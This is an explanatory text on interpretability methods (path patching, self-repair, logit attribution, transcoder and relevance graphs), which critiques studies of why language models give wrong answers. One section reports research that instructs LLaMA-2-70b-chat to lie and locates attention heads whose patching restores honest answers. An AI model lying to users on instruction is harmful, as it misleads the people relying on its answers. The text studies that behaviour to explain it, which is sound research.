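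2. Run the failing prompt with the sender (the layer 3 head) set to its output from the succeeding run and every other component held at its output from the failing run. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the failing prompt again with the sender back to normal, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after the receiver compute as usual.
4. Measure the gap.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so the result is the head's direct effect. The head contributed 1.3 more in the succeeding run, so the gap moves from −0.8 to +0.5, a recovery of 39%. When the later components could also respond, the gap rose to +0.9, a recovery of 52%. The extra 0.4 is the indirect effect.

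In the attribution table, the other components had a combined difference of 2.0 between the runs. Patching shows that 0.4 of that comes from the head. The remaining 1.6 comes from elsewhere, so even a perfect repair of this head would leave almost half of the total difference.

To find which later component was responsible for the 0.4, the researcher repeats the procedure with each later component as the receiver. This also separates two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. A head may affect the answer only through a later component, so that its direct effect is zero. Or it may write to the logits itself while a later component reads its output and strengthens or cancels its effect. The toy head is in the second case, with a direct effect of 1.3 that the later layers strengthen.

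Studies differ in what they hold fixed. Wang and colleagues hold the other attention heads fixed but let the MLP layers recompute, so the "direct" effects they report include the MLPs' responses. If some of the toy example's 0.4 came through an MLP, they would count that part as direct.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They built their prompts from 15 templates, using one-token names, and made a partner for each sentence with three unrelated names. To find what the model needs to get the right answer, they copied activations from the partner into the run on the original sentence and measured how far the logit gap fell from its average of 3.56. They were not studying errors, because the partner sentences have no right answer.

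Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, replacing three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the gap. These are the name-copying heads from Zhang and Nanda's tests, which Wang and colleagues called name movers. When they simulated such a head attending to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Replacing the two heads that lower the right name's logit raised the gap.

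Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head's attention is determined by comparing a query vector from its own position with a key vector at every earlier one. Using path patching, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and replacing their output made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They also found earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. When all other heads were replaced by their average outputs, the logit gap was still 87% of its usual size.

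Swapping the outputs of the four heads in layers 7 and 8 can also make the model give the wrong answer. These heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and Wang and colleagues reversed either signal by replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. The table gives the logit gap after each swap.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
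| Original | 3.55 (no change) | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone gives the wrong name, John, a higher logit than Mary. Reversing both signals makes John's lead nearly as large as Mary's was before.

Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model rules out John because his name is repeated, repeating Mary should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the last sentence, the average gap fell to 1.23 and the wrong name had the higher logit in 23.4% of cases. An extra sentence about John left the gap at 3.64, with the wrong name ahead in 0.4%. Such sentences would make good paired runs, though Wang and colleagues did not trace the failures in detail. They noticed that the four heads also attend to the second "Mary", but their analysis doesn't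 cover this.

The 87% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name, came within 0.1 of the whole model's gap. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, and found some that made the two gaps differ by as much as 3.09. The circuit explains the model's main route well, but not all the backup routes the model can use.

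### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. The researcher feeds all other paths the input from a different prompt, and the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is right. In a model with two layer functions, f0 and f1, the output is

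f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

There are four copies of the input x, one for each path. To test the claim that f1 makes no use of what f0 wrote, the researcher changes only the x inside the first f0. The hypothesis gets a score, the proportion explained:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output with the unlisted paths swapped / average change with all paths swapped)

Wang and colleagues compared average logit gaps, so a circuit can look accurate even if its gap is too large on some sentences and too small on others. Taking the absolute change in the gap on each example before averaging keeps these errors from cancelling out.

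Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran their main test on induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads help the model predict "athan" by finding the earlier "N" and copying what followed it. In the standard account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the mark to find what to copy. This account explained only 28.2% of what the later heads contributed. Adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches on several tokens raised it to 55.2%. They then examined the tokens where their account did worst and found that one head also makes tokens more likely just because they have appeared before. Including this effect raised the score to 73.5%.

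A high score doesn't mean the list is complete. Suppose five identical components vote on an answer and the majority decides. A list with any three of them scores 100%, because the other two can't change the result. An explanation of an error can leave out components in the same way, so correcting only the listed ones may not fix the error.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three name movers in GPT-2 small with an average, the gap fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which normally contribute little, now copied the name to the output. Wang and colleagues called eight of these backup name movers. One of the two heads that normally narrow the gap began to widen it.

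McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in the Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that it offsets about 70% of the lost contribution, so removing a head that adds 1 to the right answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.3.

Suppose later layers of the toy model compensate at this rate, and the researcher copies the layer 3 head's output from the failing run into the succeeding one. The head's direct effect is 1.3, so the swap would lower the gap from 2.5 to 1.2 without compensation, but compensation brings it back to 2.11. The head then appears to account for 12% of the difference between the runs, although its direct share is 39%.

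In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, part of the compensation came from the final vector shrinking, and part came from neurons that had less to erase once the head's output was gone. So if the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, other components may be erasing the head's output in the ordinary run, replacing it when it is missing, or both.

Backup heads are less likely to hide a head's effect when its activations are copied from the succeeding run into the failing one. If the backups had compensated in the failing run, the model would probably have answered correctly, so the head and its backups are probably all impaired there. Restoring the head alone is then enough to raise the logit gap. Removing more heads at once may not prevent compensation, since Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together and other heads still compensated. Path patching to the logits avoids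 compensation entirely because it holds the other heads fixed. But it measures only what the head writes, and a head with good backups may write a lot even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

### Layers that settle an answer and layers that write it

Attribution and patching can point to different parts of a network even when both measurements are correct. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) had LLaMA-2-70b-chat, an 80-layer model, label easy statements as true or false, with instructions either to be honest or to lie. They kept only statements that a smaller model had labelled correctly with high confidence, so that wrong answers would not come from ignorance. On scientific facts, LLaMA-2-70b-chat was right 96.2% of the time when told to be honest and 4.4% when told to lie.

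Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time. The instructions differed in length but the text after them was the same, so they lined up the last 25 positions by counting from the end. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time and found only 46 heads whose absence lowered accuracy. Copying these 46 alone, or 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83%. This was higher than when they copied every head in the five layers, so some of the other heads probably work against the honest answer.

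Direct logit attribution, by contrast, showed that the attention layers before layer 40 contributed almost nothing to the gap between the right and wrong labels, and that layers 45 to 75 contributed most of it. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the late layers mostly write out an answer that earlier layers have determined. The heads in layers 19 to 23 have a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so a researcher using only direct logit attribution would have started the search more than 20 layers too late.

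The effect of the 46 heads also depends on positions before the last one. On scientific facts, copying their activations at the last position alone raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.8%. Copying them at the last five positions raised it to 35.2%, at the last 15 to 70.4%, and at the last 20 to 81.1%. A gap curve and an attribution table for the last position would not show most of this effect.

Campbell and colleagues also copied activations in the opposite direction. The table gives accuracy on scientific facts for four lying instructions, using the same 46 heads each time. The last two columns show the results of the recovery formula and its reverse, calculated from accuracy instead of the logit gap.

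| Lying instruction | Honest run | Lying run | Honest heads in lying run | Lying heads in honest run | Share restored | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be a deceitful AI | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% | 86% | 84% |
| Answer in a lying manner | 99.4% | 2.5% | 98.1% | 32.7% | 99% | 69% |
| Manipulate the user | 96.2% | 2.5% | 78.0% | 18.2% | 81% | 83% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 96.2% | 8.2% | 88.7% | 71.1% | 91% | 29% |

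With the last instruction, copying these heads' outputs from the honest run into the lying run restores nearly all of the accuracy, but the reverse swap barely affects the honest run. Something else in the honest run seems to keep the answer correct, as in the case where C needs only one of A and B.

Campbell and colleagues chose the heads on 50 of the scientific facts with the first instruction, which makes that row the most favourable. On other subjects with the same instruction, the patch raised accuracy to between 40.2% (inventions) and 72.1% (companies). Instructed lying is also an unusual failure, since the model is told to give the wrong answer. A model that misremembers a fact may have no comparable point where it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

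### Rewordings that flip the answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied patching to mistakes that models made without being told to. They took 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and reworded them without changing the meaning. They changed the characters' names in about half and the number format in the rest, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but failed the reworded version.

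For 60 flips per model, they copied the residual stream from the original run into the reworded run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two diverged. They counted how many right answers this restored, which differs from the share of the logit gap restored.

| Model | Flips, all problems | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Answers restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
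| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck, while those of the other two models spread over many redundant routes. Qwen's rate of 0 in 60 is hard to explain this way. If a new name has as many tokens as the old one, copying the residual stream at the changed words after the first layer should undo nearly all of the rewording, because only one layer could have passed the difference to other positions. Most such flips should therefore be recoverable in any model. The positions may often not have lined up, since a number written differently can take more or fewer tokens and shift everything after it.

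Results from removing components suggest the same conclusion. Han and colleagues set the output of one layer's attention heads or MLP to zero and checked whether the answer became correct. In Qwen, zeroing an MLP corrected the answer at one or more layers for 29 of the 60 problems, and zeroing attention did so for 24, although swapping in activations from the successful run had corrected none. Each problem had 28 chances, one per layer, and if the right and wrong answers were nearly tied, almost any disturbance could change the answer. Measuring how often the same removals make the model fail problems it had solved would help distinguish a real cause from a lucky disturbance.

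The logit lens separated flips from stable answers only weakly. In all three models, the top tokens for the two wordings diverged about two layers earlier in problems that flipped. In Mistral, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average, compared with 11.6 in problems that didn't flip. But the divergence layer predicted flips with a score of only 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure of how steadily the difference grew from layer to layer did better in Mistral (0.68) and Llama, but worse in Qwen.

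Patching had a high recovery rate in Llama, but adding a fixed correction to the residual stream repaired only 12.2% of its flips, compared with 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Patching uses activations from the successful wording of the same problem, which a fixed correction doesn't have. Han and colleagues see the order of the three figures as support for their classification of failures, but it rests on only three models, and the difference between Llama and Qwen (27 of 222 flips against 14 of 195) could be chance.

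### Objects that aren't in the picture

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five models that take images as well as text. They asked the models whether a picture contained a certain object, choosing absent objects that often occur alongside the ones shown. For example, a model shown a plate without a fork may answer "yes" when asked about a fork, because forks usually lie next to plates.

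Liu and colleagues ran each model once normally and once with the image destroyed by noise. They restored one component at a time from the normal run and measured the change in the gap between the right and the wrong answer, using 1,000 questions per model. Components with a larger effect on correctly answered questions formed a "grounding" pathway, and those with a larger effect on questions where the model hallucinated formed a "hallucination" pathway.

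Across the five models, restoring a single grounding component raised the gap by an average of 0.13 to 1.59 logits on questions the model had answered correctly, and lowered it by 0.07 to 1.08 logits on questions where it had hallucinated. Liu and colleagues conclude that when a model hallucinates, these components no longer carry visual evidence and instead support the wrong answer.

The experiment's design would produce much of this reversal by itself. When the model hallucinates, the normal run is the failing run, so restoring components from it tends to move the gap towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues had also chosen the grounding components because they had a larger effect on correct answers than on hallucinated ones. Swapping activations between a hallucinating run and a correct run on closely matched pictures would show more directly which components cause the error.

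Liu and colleagues also found that the effect of restoring a whole pathway at once was on average only 0.32 of the sum of the individual effects, which they take as a sign that many components carry the same information. Two features of the calculation lower the ratio even if no components carry the same information. First, the sum ignores the signs of the individual effects, so two independent components with effects of +1 and −0.5 have a joint effect of 0.5 and a ratio of a third. Second, the sum counts effects along a chain more than once. In the toy model, the layer 3 head's total effect of 1.7 includes 0.4 that passes through later components, and restoring those components separately would count the 0.4 again.

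Liu and colleagues also scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components. This reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points, while scaling down randomly chosen components brought no consistent improvement. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the hallucination rate fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, and accuracy barely changed (84.8% to 84.6%). If half of the questions were about objects in the picture, as in the set used to choose the scaling, the share of those questions that the model correctly answered "yes" must have fallen from about 88% to 74%. Much of the improvement therefore looks like a greater tendency to answer "no".

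## A known fact against a false statement in the prompt

Most of the claims above about particular heads each rest on a single study, but in 2025 three other teams reran the experiment by Ortu and colleagues. In that experiment, a prompt falsely states that Google developed the iPhone. The reruns show how well findings about individual heads hold up when the data, the wording or the model changes.

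The full prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The logit gap is between "Apple", the true answer, and "Google", the false answer given in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a collection of nearly 22,000 facts, each paired with a plausible false alternative. They ran 10,000 prompts on GPT-2 small and another 10,000 on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each.

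In the figures below, "Apple" is the right answer, so their signs are the reverse of those Ortu and colleagues report. This choice is debatable, because "Redefine" can be read as an instruction, in which case the model should write "Google". Ortu and colleagues describe a model as confused when it writes the true token.

### Which positions and heads moved the gap

GPT-2 small scored the true token higher than the false token stated in the prompt in 4.13% of cases. Pythia-6.9B did so in about 30%.

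Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every position in the prompt. In GPT-2 small's early layers, the true token's logit was highest at the subject, "iPhone". At "iPhone" in the second sentence, the first MLP layer raised this logit from 0.9 to 1.93. The stated token's logit was highest at the word "Google". At the final position, both logits rose from below 1 to around 15, and the stated token's logit became the larger of the two after the fifth layer.

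Only attention heads can carry information from "iPhone" or "Google" to the final position, and the attention layers moved the gap more than the MLP layers. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the measurement in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). Attention layers 7 and 9 each lowered the gap by about 1.3, and no MLP layer lowered it by more than about 0.7.

Two heads, L7H2 and L7H10, supplied 75% of layer 7's push towards the stated token, and L9H6 and L9H9 supplied 65% of layer 9's. L10H7 and L11H10 together supplied about 70% of all the push towards the true token across the network.

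All of these heads attend mainly to "Google", including the two that favour "Apple". Those two lower the logit of "Google" more than any other head does, L10H7 by 1.13 and L11H10 by 1.05, and neither raises "Apple" much. When Ortu and colleagues disabled both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, got almost the same fall, from 412 to 65 true answers in 10,000, by setting only the two heads' attention to the stated token to zero. This suggests that the heads affect the answer mainly by reading that token. The fall is proportionally large but covers only about 3.5% of the prompts, because the model gave the false answer on nearly all the others even with both heads active.

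Ortu and colleagues also multiplied by 5 the attention weight that heads L10H7 and L11H10 give to the stated token, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%. A head's weights normally add up to 1, but this intervention leaves the other weights unchanged, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5, which could not occur in an ordinary run. The experiment shows that these heads can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they normally affect it.

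### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had already worked out in *Copy Suppression* (2023) what L10H7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small favour "love" because it has just appeared. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering the logit for "love". This helps when the next word is "war".

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of L10H7's behaviour this mechanism explains. For each earlier word, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that word's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier words that the logit lens ranked as the most likely continuations. They replaced everything else with averages. On web text, this reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the full head's effect, measured by KL divergence. They don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

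Copy suppression accounts for the iPhone result without requiring the heads to store who made the iPhone. Earlier heads copy "Google" from the first sentence, and L10H7 and L11H10 lower its logit because the model is about to repeat it. The same two heads lower the right name's logit in Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John, because there the word the model is about to copy is the right answer. The same behavior therefore widens the gap in the iPhone prompts and narrows it in the Mary and John sentences. Someone who saw only the attribution table for the iPhone prompts might well conclude that these heads store or retrieve facts.

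A higher logit for the true token than for the false one is also weak evidence that the model recalled the fact. Suppose "Apple" has a logit of 14 and "Google" has 15, so the gap is −1. If attention head L10H7 lowers "Google" by 2, the gap becomes +1 and the model writes "Apple", even though nothing raised the logit of "Apple". Detecting this requires tracking each logit separately.

Removing L10H7 alone makes it look less important than it is. L10H7 and L11H10 both respond to a word that the model is about to copy, so when L10H7 is missing, L11H10 has more to suppress and makes up for some of the loss. This is a form of self-repair. Ortu and colleagues avoided the problem by disabling both heads at once.

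### Answers hidden in the question

Ortu and colleagues intended to use only facts that the model gets right without the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true token was the top prediction for 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts, but for only 5,179 of the GPT-2 ones. GPT-2 therefore got nearly half of its prompts wrong even without the false statement, so the statement can't have caused those failures. Dotsinski and colleagues built new datasets that met the condition, with 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small. They also dropped prompts on which the model wrote neither of the two tokens. The main result held up, with the true token winning in 5% of the new prompts, and in 46% after they multiplied the weights by 5.

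Another flaw in the prompts affects how to interpret that 46%. Many subjects contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007" or "Nintendo DS Lite", so a model can complete these prompts correctly by copying the company's name. Campregher and colleagues found this in 62% of the original GPT-2 prompts. When they multiplied the weights of L10H7 and L11H10 by 10, which worked slightly better in their tests than 5, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts. It did so for only 23% of the remaining prompts, and for 45% of them it gave neither the true nor the false answer. About five-sixths of the true answers in this experiment therefore came from prompts that contained the answer twice, once in each mention of the subject. The intervention strengthens the heads' attention only to "Google" or its equivalent, so the model can still copy the right name from the subject.

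In Pythia-6.9B, 29% of the subjects contained the answer. On the other subjects, strengthening Pythia's three heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%, so it seems to rely more on recall.

The same flaw may explain why the result varies by topic. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts by subject and found that over half were about cars or computers, nearly all of them about which company makes a product. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made the true answer more common than the stated one for those two topics and for internet and telecom. For every other topic, the stated answer remained more common. Strengthening the heads also barely raised the share of true answers on most topics in a second dataset, but GPT-2 small recalled so few of those facts that only 228 prompts remained.

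### Repeating a sentence and answering a question

Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the true answer about half the time, with no change to its heads. The table gives the number of prompts on which it wrote each answer. The zeros result from how the researchers selected the prompts.

| Prompt | Weight of L10H7 and L11H10 on the stated token | True answer | Stated answer | Neither |
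| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Five times normal | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Five times normal | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With the repeated sentence, nearly all of the stated answers that disappeared became true ones. With the question, the heads removed 1,996 stated answers but added only 593 true ones, and the model wrote something else in the other 1,403 cases. This is what we would expect from heads that suppress a copied word and leave the model to write whatever comes next in its ranking. (Dotsinski and colleagues give the share of true answers in the last row as 94%, but this leaves out the prompts with neither answer. Of all 4,329 prompts, it is 64%.)

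The word "Redefine" matters much less than the repetition. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced it with "Review", "Fact Check", "Verify", "Validate" or "Assess", GPT-2 small still wrote the stated token in at least 93% of cases. True answers were slightly rarer with "Fact Check" (3.4%) than with "Redefine" (5.0%). The model seems to be completing a sentence it has just seen, whatever the prompt tells it to do with the claim. A high rate of false answers on this task is therefore weak evidence that the model has accepted the claim.

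### When the statement is true

Campregher and colleagues tested whether heads L10H7 and L11H10 suppress only tokens that conflict with facts the model learned in training, or any token that the model is about to copy. They replaced the false statement with a true one, making the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads target falsehoods, strengthening them should make little difference. If they suppress copying in general, strengthening them should make true answers rarer.

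True answers became steadily rarer as the weights increased. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at 5 times the normal weights and less than 70% at 10 times. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10 times, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". The intervention only multiplies a head's existing attention, so it would have had no effect on a head with no attention on true statements. Large multipliers damage a model in any case, but when Campregher and colleagues strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small on the original prompts, the model mostly kept giving the stated answer up to a multiplier of 10.

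This rules out heads that act only on false statements, but it doesn't measure how the heads, at their normal strength, act on true statements. Setting the heads' weights to zero would show that. If the logit of "Apple" then rose, the heads must normally lower it.

A third rerun, *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025), also confirms that the contest in GPT-2 takes place mainly in later layers and in a few specialised heads, but it reaches a different conclusion about the heads that favour the fact. It describes them as "copy regulators", which penalise copying false information and reward copying true information, whereas general copy suppression would penalise both. The test with true statements favours Campregher and colleagues, at least for strengthened heads. The disagreement has not been settled, and Ortu and colleagues don't seem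 to have published a reply to any of the reruns. The three reruns are also not fully independent, because they share a co-author, Maria Heuss, and at least two of them adapted the original code.

### A weaker result on Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues then applied the method to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, using 13,120 prompts that met their conditions. With the logit lens, the logits of both tokens stayed near zero for the first 15 layers. They rose slowly until layer 20, after which the curves resembled Pythia's. The last layer supplied about half of each logit's final value.

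We can learn little from the jump in the last layer about whether that layer raised one answer's logit more than the other's. If "Apple" goes from 7 to 14 and "Google" from 8 to 15, the last layer adds about half of each final logit, but the gap is −1 before and after. A plot of the gap would show whether the last layer changed it.

Changing the heads also had less effect than in GPT-2 small. One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the stated token, while support for the true token was spread over several heads, led by L28H15 and L31H14. Dotsinski and colleagues disabled L27H20 in one experiment and multiplied the attention of the other two by 5 in another. They describe both changes as only mildly effective, with the share of true answers rising from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2 small, strengthening two heads had raised the share from 5% to 46%.

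Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that either the lens missed the specialised heads or Llama doesn't rely on just a few heads. Another possibility is that Llama uses a different mechanism to choose between the known fact and the false statement.

If the lens is the problem, the first 15 layers may hold information about both answers in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. The experiments on heads can't rule this out, because Dotsinski and colleagues used the same projection to choose which heads to change. That projection would attribute almost no effect to a head that acts through later components, like those Campbell and colleagues found in LLaMA-2-70b-chat. The weak effect is evidence against L27H20, or the pair L28H15 and L31H14, controlling the answer as L10H7 and L11H10 do in GPT-2 small, but other heads might.

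There is some independent support for the idea that larger models divide a behaviour among more heads. In the 2024 version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues found heads that do copy suppression in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but these heads made much smaller direct contributions than those in smaller models. They suggest that models with more heads divide copy suppression among them. However, the number of heads can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthening three of them was enough to bring true answers to about 50%.

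Averaging over prompts can also make contributions to the gap look more evenly spread across heads than they are. Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favours the stated token when the answer is a place and the true token when it is a language. Its contribution to the gap averages close to zero but has a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts, so ranking heads by their average over the whole dataset would miss it. Sorting the Llama prompts by type of answer before ranking the heads would show whether the same happens there.

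The case for a different mechanism comes mainly from another task. When McDougall and colleagues tested the Llama-2 models on sentences like the one about Mary and John, the direct contributions were even smaller. They found no division between heads that raise the right name's logit and heads that lower it, and concluded that these models probably solve the task in a qualitatively different way. But their evidence also comes from direct contributions, which would be small if the heads acted mainly through later layers.

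Activation patching could help separate these explanations because it doesn't depend on the lens. The prompt without the false statement can serve as the successful run, since Dotsinski and colleagues kept only facts that the model completes correctly on its own. The last sentence is the same in both prompts, so its tokens line up when counted from the end. Copying head outputs at those positions from the successful run into the run with the false statement, first one head at a time and then in larger groups, would show how many heads it takes to restore the gap. If a few earlier heads restored most of it, the heads identified with the lens were the wrong ones. If it took dozens, the computation is spread across many heads. Neither Ortu and colleagues nor Dotsinski and colleagues ran this comparison.

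## Comparing attribution graphs of right and wrong answers

Path patching can trace how one component affects the gap through another, but each route needs separate runs. An attribution graph estimates all the direct links for one prompt at once. Its nodes are input tokens, internal states at particular layers and positions, and one or more output scores. Each edge's weight estimates how much one node contributed directly to another. By comparing the graphs of a successful run and a failed run, a researcher can look for the earliest nodes that differ and trace their effects to the gap.

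Transcoder graphs replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are easier to interpret but need training for each model. Relevance graphs trace the logit gap back through the original model. They need no extra training, but their nodes are harder to interpret.

### Transcoder graphs

Single neurons make poor nodes because many respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as the end of a plural subject. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. A feature's activation is the dot product of the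 stream with the feature's reading vector, or zero if the product falls below a threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features. When they ran the model with this transcoder in place of its MLP layers, the top token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts.

For studying a particular prompt, they correct the stand-in in two ways. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version, and this difference becomes an error node in the graph. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values in the original run. The stand-in then gives exactly the original logits on that prompt, and the direct links between features become linear. The edge from node i to node j is

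A(i→j) = a(i) × w(i→j)

where a(i) is the activation of node i, and w(i→j) is how much one unit of i adds to the input of j through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The input to a feature, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. An edge from a feature into the gap resembles a neuron's row in direct logit attribution, except that it also includes what the frozen heads pass on. The graph adds the edges further back, which direct logit attribution lacks.

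One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features for writing a given letter in the right place, which raise the score of "DAG".

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, since around a hundred features are active at each token. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

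### Using the logit gap as the target

Current tools accept a logit gap as the target, though not by default. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for transcoder graphs, and have used it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. By default, the library builds the graph for the ten most probable next tokens, or for fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability. When the wrong token alone has 95%, the graph has no node for the right one. The library also accepts other functions of the logits, including the difference between two of them. Version 0.5.0 includes a worked example of custom targets, but its documented command-line options don't include one, so a researcher has to set the gap in Python. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* explains how to do the same in the Inseq library for input attribution,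 which scores only the input tokens.

The target also affects which features survive pruning. A default graph keeps a feature that raises both answers' logits equally, but pruning removes it when the target is the logit gap, unless it also affects the gap through other features.

### Relevance graphs

Tan and colleagues build their graphs without transcoders, using a method called AttnLRP. It is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a quantity at the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each node's share among the nodes that fed it. Nonlinear steps have no exact division, so the method needs a rule for each kind. In practice, researchers build the rules into the ordinary gradient calculation. Let h(i) be the residual stream at one layer and position, and h(i,k) its k-th entry. The relevance of that node is

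R(i) = sum over k of h(i,k) × ∂gap/∂h(i,k)

where the gradient follows the modified rules. For the edges, Tan and colleagues store the gradient g(j) at each node j in a later layer, treat it as a constant, and compute

A(i→j) = sum over k of h(i,k) × ∂(h(j) · g(j)) / ∂h(i,k)

Each target node needs its own backward pass, so they process several nodes in one batch. For a 1,508-token input to Qwen3-0.6B, batches of eight cut the time from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds.

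The method drops nodes with an absolute relevance below 0.01. Between each pair of layers, it then keeps the largest edges that together make up 85% of the total absolute weight. It discards everything that doesn't lead to the final position in the last layer. The method can handle agent transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens, for which a transcoder graph would be enormous.

Each node in these graphs is the entire residual stream at one position, so its relevance shows how much that position mattered but not what information there mattered. AttnLRP also doesn't strictly conserve relevance from layer to layer, so the contributions may not add up to the gap. Tan and colleagues subtract the right answer's logit from the wrong answer's, so positive relevance in their figures supports the wrong answer.

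### Matching the nodes and edges of two runs

Two transcoder graphs of the same model share a set of features, so a researcher can match their nodes by feature, layer and position. The simplest comparison lists the edges into the logit gap in each graph. The invented figures below show how these edges add up to the toy model's final gap, which is +2.5 in the successful run and −0.8 in the failed one.

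| Node | Succeeding run | Failing run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature A | +2.0 | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| Feature B | −0.4 | −1.4 | 1.0 |
| All other features and tokens | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Error nodes | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gap | +2.5 | −0.8 | 3.3 |

Feature A accounts for about half the difference. To find out why A was weaker in the failing run, the researcher compares its incoming edges in the same way, and continues back through the graph until reaching either the words that differ between the prompts or an error node. Error nodes account for 18% of the difference in this example, and the graph can't trace that part any further.

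An edge can differ because the source feature was less active or because attention carried less of it. The difference splits accordingly:

A(succ) − A(fail) = (a(succ) − a(fail)) × w(succ) + a(fail) × (w(succ) − w(fail))

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 in both runs, and one head carries it to the final position with an attention weight of 0.6 in the correct run and 0.1 in the incorrect run. If each unit of activation contributes 1 logit at an attention weight of 1, the edge weights are 1.8 and 0.3. Since the feature is equally active in both runs, the entire difference of 1.5 logits comes from attention.

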